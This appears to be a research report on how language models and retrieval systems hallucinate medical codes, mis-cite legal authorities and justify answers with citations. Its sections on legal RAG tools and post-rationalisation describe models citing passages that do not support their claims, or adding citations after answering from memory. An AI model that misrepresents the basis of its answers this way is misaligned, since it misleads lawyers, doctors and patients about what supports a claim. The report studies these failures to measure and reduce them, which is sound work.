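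The setting with supplied phrases gives clearer evidence that a code can exist and still be wrong. Excluding invented codes, only 34.8% of GPT-5.2's codes matched the reference, along with 48.1% of Sonnet's and 52.4% of Opus's. For GPT-5.2, this exclusion raised accuracy by five percentage points, from 29.8%, so a filter for non-existent codes would have left most of its errors in place.

Some of these errors are differences of detail. In one list of blood results, the original annotators linked "Creat" to the code for a creatinine measurement, while the re-annotation links it to the code for a creatinine measurement in serum, the liquid part of blood. A model that gave the first code would get no credit. The partial-credit score in the table addresses this by rewarding answers whose numerical representation is close to that of the expected concept. This similarity can be misleading, since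 the entries for a collapsed left lung and a collapsed right lung read almost alike, but a surgeon must not confuse them.

The search can also leave the right entry off the shortlist, as with the engineering tools. It compares the quoted phrase with official concept names, so when the phrase is "K", it has to find "Serum potassium measurement" from one letter. The published scores do not separate these failures from poor choices among good candidates.

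Systems built for coding never invented a code, because they can only select from the vocabulary. KIRI, an open-source dictionary-based program, reached 77.3% precision and 77.9% recall, but it had the advantage of training on notes annotated in the same style. Amazon Comprehend Medical reached only 40.2% precision and 49.9% recall, even when the researchers considered its five best guesses for each phrase.

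### Why models cannot work out a code

A model can often guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its parts, but it cannot do that with an arbitrary number. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested how well models recall codes when there is no clinical note to interpret. They gave GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the official names of 18,988 entries in the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs and symptoms of disease, and asked for the codes. The models got about 9% right, and 17–18% right on 4,023 names of cell components from the Gene Ontology.

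The best predictors of whether a model gave the correct code were how often the code appears in the biomedical literature and how often curators had used the entry to describe a disease or protein. A name from the Human Phenotype Ontology appears on average about 30,900 times in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, but its code appears only 1.1 times. A model can therefore have seen a symptom's name many times in training and its code almost never. For entries that curators had never used, which make up 40% of the Human Phenotype Ontology and 54% of the cell components, the models gave the correct code for fewer than one in 200.

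Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appears in discharge summaries and how often models invent a code for it. This does not contradict the earlier result, because doctors constantly write "hypertension" without its SNOMED CT number, so frequent use of the word gives a model little chance to learn the code.

Further training on codes helps a model only with the codes in the training set. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) trained a small Llama model on 200 name-identifier pairs from each of three vocabularies. For cell components, the model learned 77% of the codes it was trained on. Among codes outside the training set, 0.7% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 1.8% from right to wrong. It learned almost nothing from the Human Phenotype Ontology pairs.

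Results differed for the third vocabulary, gene symbols. The symbol TP53 resembles its name, "tumor protein p53", and GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 95.3% of proteins without extra training. After training on 200 symbol-to-protein pairs, the Llama model went from wrong to right on 13.9% of unseen symbols and from right to wrong on 6.0%, a net gain of about eight points. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the gain to the symbols being meaningful. But gene symbols also appear far more often in the literature than the codes do, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning.

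These two studies used models that companies have since replaced, and newer models may reproduce more codes correctly. But they will still have trouble with codes that rarely appeared in their training data, because a code can't be worked out from the codes near it.

### Checking the identifier and the label

If a model cannot reliably recall a code, software can check the code before anyone uses it. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails*, the documentation of an open-source validation tool, recommends that the model supply both an identifier and the official label. The tool then makes three checks:

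1. The identifier exists in the ontology.
2. The entry lies in the permitted branch, for instance among biological processes.
3. The label matches the official label for that identifier.

In the documentation's example, a model describes the gene BRCA1 with GO:0005515 and the label "DNA binding". The identifier exists, but its official label is "protein binding", so the tool reports a mismatch. An identifier such as GO:9999999 would fail because the Gene Ontology has no such entry.

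The same example also illustrates the branch check, apparently by accident. The sample configuration permits only biological processes, but the Gene Ontology classes protein binding (GO:0005515) as a molecular function, meaning something a molecule does rather than a larger process to which it contributes. The tool should therefore reject GO:0005515 even with the right label, and a developer who copied the example would need to permit molecular functions for the correct pair to pass.

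LinkML claims that asking for both pieces of information "dramatically reduces" hallucinations because a model has to get two related facts right at once, but the page gives no measurements. The request does not teach the model any codes, so there is little reason to expect better recall. On the figures above, GPT-4o would fail at its first attempt on about nine in ten entries from the Human Phenotype Ontology, even if it had chosen the right concept each time. It also could not be relied on to notice the mistake. When Pericharla and colleagues gave it a code and asked for the name, it answered correctly for 18.4% of the cell components and 0.2% of the Human Phenotype Ontology entries.

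The tool can stop a mismatched label and code from entering a database, which is useful because a lookup of the code alone would accept GO:0005515 for DNA binding. If official labels are unique, though, a developer could get the same protection by asking the model only for the label and having ordinary software look up the code. Asking for both then mainly helps to reveal when a model has confused two concepts, giving the label of one and the code of the other. It also produces false alarms when the model uses a synonym, such as "heart attack" where the official label is "myocardial infarction".

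LinkML recommends returning the error message to the model so it can try again. In the example, the message gives "protein binding" as the expected label. The model can then find the code for DNA binding, which was the intended term, or it can just copy the expected label. Copying the label passes the check but changes the claim about the gene. A safer message would include an instruction to recheck the source text before changing the code or the label.

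### Correct labels on the wrong patient

Even when a code and its label match, they may not fit the patient. Born and colleagues list links that their company's software had proposed and Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed from the test set. In one note, a man "admitted that he had lost 10 lbs", and the software attached the code 32485007, Hospital admission. This would pass all three of LinkML's checks, because the code is real, it belongs to the branch for procedures, and the label is official, but the sentence is about weight loss.

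The software also coded "assist" as a clinical procedure in a note about a daughter who could "assist" with her mother's history, and it coded "Oral" in the name of a tablet as the mouth. In a more dangerous case, it attached the code for vomiting to a patient with headaches, nausea and "no vomiting". The annotation rules allowed this because a code only had to match a concept mentioned in the text, whether or not the patient had it. If a decision-support system treated that code as a diagnosis, it would recommend treatment for a symptom the patient didn't have.

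To catch these errors, a person or program has to go back to the sentence and record whether the finding is present, absent or about someone else. A second model can do some of this work, as Haiku did, but it also makes mistakes. Haiku rejected a link between "VII" and the facial nerve because VII is a cranial nerve, even though the facial nerve is the seventh cranial nerve.

### Made-up medical terms

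Invented details can also come from the note the model is given. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, clinical sign or disease, and had physicians validate them. They gave the cases to six language models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail instead of flagging it as doubtful.

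Without a warning, the six models hallucinated in 50–82% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to output only their most probable words made no significant difference.

These percentages do not predict how often the problem arises in a clinic, because doctors rarely put imaginary diseases in their notes. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the experiment as unlike real use for this reason. Misspellings, misheard dictation and text written by another model could still introduce meaningless terms. The harm would also depend on what is fabricated. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 45 questions about non-existent things to five models as part of a test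 in orthodontics. They point out that acting on a fabricated treatment protocol is quite different from relying on a fabricated citation.

A vocabulary can help if software looks up the term in the note before the model answers. An imaginary syndrome has no entry, so the system can prompt the doctor to clarify it, although a missing entry might also be a typing error or a newly described disease. A similarity search like the one Born and colleagues used would be less safe. It returns the five nearest concepts even if none is close, so unless the model abstains, the imaginary syndrome receives a real code with a valid check digit and a matching official label.

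## Legal research tools whose citations do not support the answer

Retrieval almost stopped language models from inventing medical codes, but many of the codes they chose were still wrong. Legal research tools have a similar weakness. A tool that retrieves court decisions from a database usually cites real ones. But a lawyer cites a case for what the court decided, and the court may have decided the opposite of what the tool claims.

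LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both sell assistants that use RAG. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* and concluded that LexisNexis's could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

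### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI on 202 questions. Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance by the company's own lawyers. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without a legal database. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or changes over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not later pick questions that made the tools look bad.

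They scored the answers by hand. Each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal, and a correct answer also received one of three labels:

- **Grounded:** it cites valid sources for its key statements.
- **Misgrounded:** it cites a source that does not support the statement or does not apply.
- **Ungrounded:** it cites nothing for its key statements.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, so this section uses the word for both false statements and false claims that a source supports a statement. As an example of a misgrounded answer, they imagine a tool that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning. A reader who trusted the citation would be wrong about the statement's legal basis.

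| Product, as tested in spring 2024 | Correct and grounded | Refused or ungrounded | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | 17–19% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three. Ask Practical Law AI's rate in the last column is about as low as Lexis+ AI's, mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. If the middle column is left out, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 40–50% for the other two products. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Each extra statement was another chance of an error, as with the engineering adviser that named 19 tools per answer.

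The tools also hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. In one answer, Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the court had held the opposite. Westlaw had already found the right case, so a better search would not have prevented the error.

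LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these rates because they appear to describe older versions of the products. The researchers also chose difficult questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

### An overruled case and the five questions

One of the published errors concerns whether police may search a car without a warrant when the driver cannot produce identification. Lexis+ AI answered that a limited search of places where the driver might have hidden a wallet is reasonable. It described a California case, *Arturo D.*, in which the court had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. But *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

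Both cases exist, so looking them up would not reveal a problem. *Lopez* is also the right case to read because it addresses the same question and is the later decision. Lexis+ AI did worse on this point when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal trials. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

The citation does not support the answer, though a quick check might miss this. A court that overturns a rule normally describes the rule first, so a passage in *Lopez* could well match the tool's account of *Arturo D.* That passage would support a statement about what the earlier court did, but not the advice that police may make such a search today.

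Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool used *Lopez* to produce its answer, because the product lists the documents it retrieved but not the passages it passed to the model. The model may have taken the old rule from the description in *Lopez* without accounting for the outcome, or it may have produced the rule from its training data and added the citation afterwards.

The last question, whether the concept is sound, in law means whether a rule is still in force. Legal publishers run citators, services that flag cases whose rulings later courts have rejected. A citator check on *Lopez* would not flag a problem, because the overturned case is the one the answer only discusses. The same thing happened in a trial question that Magesh and colleagues left out of their rates. Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme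 Court overturned in 2022. It cited a different case that describes *Casey*, and the citator showed a positive symbol beside that case. To catch such errors, software would have to check every case an answer relies on, including those it only mentions.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it generated the answer, then added citations and left out any case with a warning flag. This would remove the warning but leave the bad rule in the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore check whether a source's text agrees with a claim and whether the source gives legal authority for it for the relevant place, date and court.

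### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests measured different things, so they cannot show whether the 2024 rates have fallen. The more favourable results come from Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), for which the company collected answers to 200 questions in July 2025. When they gave an answer, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialised products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average for the quality of their sources. All four scored 74–78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

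Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing from the benchmark. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is its customer. The benchmark's score for sources combines relevance, validity and strength, so it does not show how many answers cited a real source that failed to support them.

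*Benchmarking Legal RAG* by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), another Stanford study, does test Westlaw and LexisNexis tools for surveying the law of all 50 states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, where answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made fewer false claims but found only 29% of the laws.

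When asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment pay, Westlaw answered yes for Alaska and cited provisions on recovering food benefits and on child support. The provisions are real, but none of them authorizes the deduction.

Some of the researchers had built a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. They found that 135 of its 181 apparent false claims were correct, because government lawyers had missed those laws when they compiled the answer key. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not make the full correction for the commercial tools, so the 92% cannot be fairly compared with the other two scores. They did check three questions for every tool, and only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false claims on those questions were correct. They also had to cut most of the context from their Westlaw questions because the tool limits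 each question to 300 characters.

Lawyers still encounter this problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The defender says the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often give a plausible answer and cite a case that does not support it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The paper also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker counts detected cases, so it is weak evidence of any product's error rate.

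### Citation precision and citation recall

Magesh and colleagues judged whole answers. A finer method scores each citation:

1. Split the answer into claims that each make sense alone. "It was reversed" has to become "The Court of Appeals reversed the judgment in *Smith*".
2. For each claim, collect the passages that the answer cites for it.
3. Test whether each passage entails the claim, meaning that a careful reader who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim. This is a looser test than the formal entailment that software can compute from an ontology.
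4. Calculate two scores.

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Citation recall = claims that their citations support ÷ all claims

Suppose a tool answers a question about rental deposits in an imaginary state with five claims and six citations.

| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days | Housing Act, section 5 | Yes |
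| A landlord who is late owes double | Housing Act, section 6 | Yes |
| | *Adams v. Hill* | No, it concerns unpaid rent |
| The tenant must first send a written demand | *Baker v. Lowe* | No, the court rejected this |
| The landlord may deduct the cost of repairs | None | |
| The tenant has two years to sue | Housing Act, section 9 | Yes |
| | *Cole v. Price* | Yes |

Four of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%.

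If the developer adds a filter that deletes the citation to *Baker v. Lowe*, precision rises to 4/5, or 80%, while recall stays at 60%. The false claim about a written demand remains, but readers no longer have the source that would expose it. A developer who reported only precision could present this as an improvement, although Magesh and colleagues criticised exactly this in Westlaw's tool.

Both scores treat all claims as equally important. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has several citations for the title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months". The scores can also differ when passages support a claim only in combination, such as a section that sets a penalty and another that defines who must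 pay it. Neither passage supports the claim alone, so a scorer has to decide whether to combine them. Neither score measures whether the passage is still good law, so the first row would still be marked "yes" if the legislature had repealed section 5.

### How reliable automatic judges are

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model or a smaller classifier trained to recognise entailment instead. They test the model by comparing its results with human judgements. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

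In recent studies, agreement between automated judges and people varies with the material. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a judge with two people on 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a verbatim quote. The judge agreed with one person on 91% of the pairs (kappa 0.86) and with the other on 89% (kappa 0.81), while the two people agreed with each other on 91%. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and a legal expert on whether a source cited in a Chinese legal report exists, says what the report claims and applies. The three judges in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) agreed with human annotators on 80–95% of claims.

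*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which looked at long research answers, found much lower agreement. The judge and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised these figures to 75% and 81%.

The direction of the judge's errors also matters. In 85% of the disagreements in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. In the clinical test, the judge was never more lenient than either person. If a lenient judge accepted *Baker v. Lowe* in the example above, precision would rise from 67% to 83% and recall from 60% to 80%. A published score therefore means little without a human check on the same kind of text.

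*Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tests whether AI can find bad citations in American legal briefs. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added statements by language models about what courts had held. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings pointed to a real error. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its warnings were correct. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained an error. Errors should be rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

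Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. A lookup there failed to find 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

### Citations attached after the answer

A citation can pass all these tests and still be unfaithful if the cited material did not influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also requires that the model retrieved the document and that the document supports the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a passage that agrees. Some systems work this way by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources later.

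Wallat and colleagues looked for the behaviour in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG and that writes answers and citations together. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage, they took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than reporting its source.

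When the researchers planted text in an unrelated passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of tests. The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. The 57% figure is the share of tests with planted text in which the model cited the altered passage, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's summary says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness.

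Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one test, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

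Across four sets of questions, planting words moved the citation to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 3–15% of tests. The control tests, which had no planted words, mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 79–90% of tests with planted words and 100% of control tests, so the high rate only reflected how the researchers had chosen the passages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models with extra training that rewarded correct answers, and none of them cited more faithfully.

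A moved citation is still indirect evidence, since the planted words give the new passage a little real support. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) instead took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. A model that then gives the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original has answered from memory. Across six small models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%, and within one family of models it tended to rise with size. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

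These rates depend on the alteration. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. A model may ignore a passage because the date in it looks absurd, which would not happen with a genuine source.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment classifier could not tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation for ordinary use, but it does not fit their test. None of the 7-billion-parameter model's 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed date, so the classifier should have rejected them for lack of support. Instead, it scored them higher than the other claims. The result also shows that a small entailment classifier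 can overlook a wrong date.

### Verifying a claim and predicting the system

Whether an unfaithful citation is a problem depends on what the reader wants from it. A lawyer who needs to know whether tenants have two years to sue can read section 9 of the Housing Act. If the section sets a two-year limit and is still in force, it supports the claim, whether the model read it before or after writing the answer. Lawyers often remember a rule and then look up its source, and a court would not object.

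Abbas and colleagues take a stricter view, that a passage cannot confirm a claim unless the claim came from that passage. This goes too far for a reader who opens the passage, because what the statute says does not depend on how the model found it. The objection is stronger when sources conflict, because a model that searches for supporting passages may cite the one decision that supports its answer and omit several that reject it. Citation precision would be perfect, but the lawyer would still have to search for contrary cases.

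A reader cannot rely on an unfaithful citation to predict what the system will do next. Suppose the legislature extends the period for suing to three years, and the law firm updates its database. If the tool took its answer from section 9, the answer should change. If the answer came from the model's training, the tool may still answer two years while citing a section that now specifies three. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues in effect simulated such an amendment, and in their larger models nearly all the outdated answers would have come with a citation.

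The same goes for a developer who traces a bad answer to a document and deletes the document, expecting the error to disappear. As with the penicillin allergy, the developer can first delete the document from a copy of the database and see whether the answer changes. A lawyer who subscribes to a commercial product cannot run this test because they have no access to the database.

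## Answers derived from the definitions in an ontology

To find out whether a court decision supports a claim, someone has to read it and judge what it implies. An ontology can save part of this work because software can compute some of what follows from its entries. If the statement a user needs is among those consequences, it is true as long as the entries are true. But the ontology's definitions can't answer many of the questions people ask, such as what is wrong with a particular patient.

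### Inference over an ontology

Experts write many ontologies in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. An OWL ontology contains axioms, which are statements in a logical form, and annotations, which are ordinary text such as labels, definitions and comments. Yang and colleagues illustrate inference with two axioms:

- Every graduate is a student (Graduate ⊑ Student).
- Every student is affiliated with a department (Student ⊑ ∃affiliatedWith.Department).

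"Graduate" here means a graduate student. The symbol ⊑ means that everything of the first kind is also of the second, and ∃ means "at least one". A reasoner, a program that works out the consequences of axioms, combines the two axioms and derives that every graduate is affiliated with a department, although nobody entered that statement. It can't determine which department. It also can't reverse the second axiom to conclude that everyone affiliated with a department is a student, since a professor may be affiliated with one without being a student.

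Inference can also replace the target of a link with a broader term. In the Gene Ontology, mesoderm formation is part of mesoderm morphogenesis, the process that shapes the mesoderm (a layer of cells in the early embryo). Mesoderm morphogenesis is a kind of tissue morphogenesis, so mesoderm formation is also part of a tissue morphogenesis.

Reasoners ignore annotations. If an editor had mentioned departments only in the text definition of "student", a reasoner could not conclude that graduates are affiliated with a department, though a person reading the definition could.

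### Why "not entailed" does not mean "false"

The two axioms don't entail that every graduate has a supervisor, and they don't entail the opposite. Reasoners work under the open-world assumption that the ontology may be incomplete, so a statement it doesn't entail may still be true. People read a railway timetable under a closed-world assumption, so if it lists no train at 10:15, they conclude that there isn't one. The engineering adviser's list of 82 tools is also closed, because it determines what the adviser may recommend.

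Confusing the two assumptions could harm a patient. If a medical ontology contains no link between a drug and liver damage, a reasoner will report that the link is not entailed. A doctor who took this to mean that the drug is safe for the liver would be treating missing information as evidence of safety.

To prove a statement false, a reasoner needs axioms that contradict it, such as one stating that no student is a department. Yang and colleagues explain their method in a simple logic that cannot express "not". When their system, OA-RAG, checks a statement, it can return only "entailed", "not entailed" or "unknown name". A check can therefore confirm a model's belief but never refute it, although other facts from the ontology may still lead the model to change its answer.

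### How OA-RAG answers a question

OA-RAG combines a language model with an ontology and a reasoner. It works in four steps:

1. **First answer.** The model reasons about the question without the ontology and gives a preliminary answer.
2. **Queries.** The model can send up to ten queries. It can fetch the entry for a concept, ask whether a statement is entailed, or ask for all concepts that meet certain conditions.
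3. **Final answer.** Software removes failed and empty results and returns the rest to the model, along with any draft answer from the previous step. The model then answers again. If no results remain, it answers from its own knowledge.
4. **Evidence and grounding level.** A further prompt tells the model that its answer is final. The model lists the results it relied on and chooses one of four levels to describe how well they support the answer.

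Queries use concept names instead of codes, which keeps the model from inventing codes. If a name doesn't match an entry, the software returns the five closest names. If a concept search finds nothing, the software searches the text of the entries by keyword, which can find facts that appear only in annotations.

| Grounding level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Entailed | The answer follows strictly from the results, with nothing added |
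| Supported | The answer is a reasonable inference, but it requires interpretation or the model's own knowledge |
| Related | The results are relevant but don't settle the answer, or they point to a different one |
| Unrelated | The results have no bearing on the question or the answer |

The system uses the word "entailed" both as a verdict on a query, which the reasoner computes, and as a grounding level for an answer, which the language model assigns and no program checks. A user who sees "entailed" beside an answer could easily mistake the language model's label for a proof.

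### The halothane case

One of the published examples is an exam question about a woman who falls ill five days after an emergency appendectomy. She had inhaled a general anaesthetic and received a unit of red blood cells. Eosinophils make up 13% of her white blood cells, and a biopsy shows massive death of liver tissue. The possible causes include an adverse effect of the anaesthetic and excessive destruction of red blood cells.

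The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first chose the destruction of red blood cells, reasoning that it releases haemoglobin that is toxic to the liver. Its fourth and last query fetched the SNOMED CT entry for halothane hepatitis. The entry classes the disease as a drug-induced hepatitis, or liver inflammation, and lists the anaesthetic halothane as the causative agent and the liver as the site. The model then changed its answer to the anaesthetic, which was correct.

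The entry establishes that halothane causes halothane hepatitis, but the model also had to conclude that this patient has the disease. The facts quoted from the entry don't mention eosinophils or the five-day delay, which medical literature links to the disease. *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury* reports that a raised eosinophil count often accompanies liver injury from halothane, and *Insights into medication-induced liver injury* reports that jaundice develops 2 to 14 days after the anaesthetic. The published extract of the question doesn't name the anaesthetic. Isoflurane, a similar drug, produces the same harmful substance in the body in smaller amounts and carries a lower risk.

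By the definitions in the table, this answer is supported but not entailed. A doctor could confirm the part of the argument that rests on the ontology in seconds, but she would still have to judge the diagnosis. The entry describes only the disease, so she would also need a rule of practice before deciding on treatment.

The case offers some evidence that the system used what it cites, because the model gave a different answer after the query than before it. The legal research tools don't let their users make this comparison. The model also had more time to reason before its second answer, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Yang and colleagues omit the first three queries, so readers can't tell whether the model thought of halothane hepatitis itself or found the name in an earlier result.

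### Three tests with two small models

Yang and colleagues tested OA-RAG with Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (9 billion). One of the three researchers works for SNOMED International, which publishes one of the ontologies used in the tests.

For the first test, a program generated 1,500 questions from the axioms of the Gene Ontology, SNOMED CT and FoodOn, an ontology of foods. A reasoner could work out every answer. The second test reused nearly all the questions but moved some of the knowledge from axioms into text definitions, just as the link between students and departments might appear only in the definition of "student". The third test used 6,781 existing medical questions, mostly from exams, with SNOMED CT as the ontology.

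The table compares the model's first reasoning alone with the full system. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama, first reasoning | Llama, OA-RAG | Qwen, first reasoning | Qwen, OA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms, multiple choice | 43.4 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 79.9 |
| Axioms, open questions | 4.8 | 45.0 | 9.2 | 62.0 |
| Axioms and text, multiple choice | 43.8 | 52.2 | 63.9 | 73.7 |
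| Axioms and text, open questions | 4.5 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 23.2 |
| Medical questions | 61.9 | 62.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |

The large gains are in the first two tests, where the questions are about the contents of a particular ontology and a model without access to it has to guess.

The system often failed to find the facts it needed. Across both models and the first two tests, it retrieved all the necessary evidence for 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of the open ones, which offer no answer options to look up. When the models had the evidence, they cited it in at least 95% of multiple-choice questions and 78% of open ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but a model can cite the right fact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

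Exact queries did worst when the knowledge was in the text. On the 200 open questions about the Gene Ontology, Qwen's exact queries found a correct concept for 106 in the first test and 15 in the second. In the second test, Qwen left 62.5% of the questions unanswered and answered 22% correctly, while a simpler system that searched the text of the entries answered 42% correctly.

### How far to trust a self-assigned level

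On the medical questions, 94.9% of the answers Qwen labelled entailed were correct, as were 82.1% of those it labelled supported. Together these labels covered 39.7% of the questions. Of the remaining answers, 72.1% were correct. Because accuracy differed by label, a hospital could use the labels to decide which answers a person should check first.

These accuracies by level aren't comparable with the 84.9% in the table, because they pool all the questions, while the 84.9% is an average over six question sets that weights each set equally, regardless of size. The accuracies by level imply that overall accuracy on the pooled questions is between about 76% and 81%.

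About one in twenty "entailed" answers was marked wrong. An answer strictly derived from true statements can't be false, so some of these answers may not have been entailed, and others may reflect errors in SNOMED CT or in the exam's answer key.

The labels may also depend on the model. Llama labeled 70.0% of its answers across the three tests as entailed or supported, compared with 53.2% for Qwen, even though Qwen was considerably better at retrieving useful evidence. Llama may have applied these labels to its own answers more leniently.

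Research on self-reported confidence gives similar grounds for caution. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the size of the two in OA-RAG, give near-maximum confidence scores over 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. Larger models can do better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and found that the confidence stated with each answer distinguished right from wrong answers well. But when they kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, the confidence for 4–9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

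This comparison is indirect, because a grounding level describes the evidence for an answer rather than the model's confidence in it. It still suggests that a developer should test several wordings of the final prompt before using the label "entailed" to decide which answers skip human review. Software could also reserve that label for answers that restate something the reasoner has verified, and let the model choose among the other three labels.

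### What the trace is worth when accuracy hardly changes

Consulting the ontology raised Qwen's average on six sets of medical questions from 84.7% to 84.9%. Switching off the keyword search gave 85.1%, so differences of this size mean little. Reasoning before the first query mattered more, since Qwen averaged about 79% without it.

The halothane case shows that the system can correct a wrong answer, but the net gain is so small that either such corrections were rare or nearly as many correct answers became wrong.

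Most of these questions are about a patient's situation, and definitions seldom answer them. OA-RAG prompts the model to answer such questions from its own knowledge. Qwen sent an average of two queries per question, and 84% of the queries only fetched an entry, so the system worked mostly as a dictionary on medical questions.

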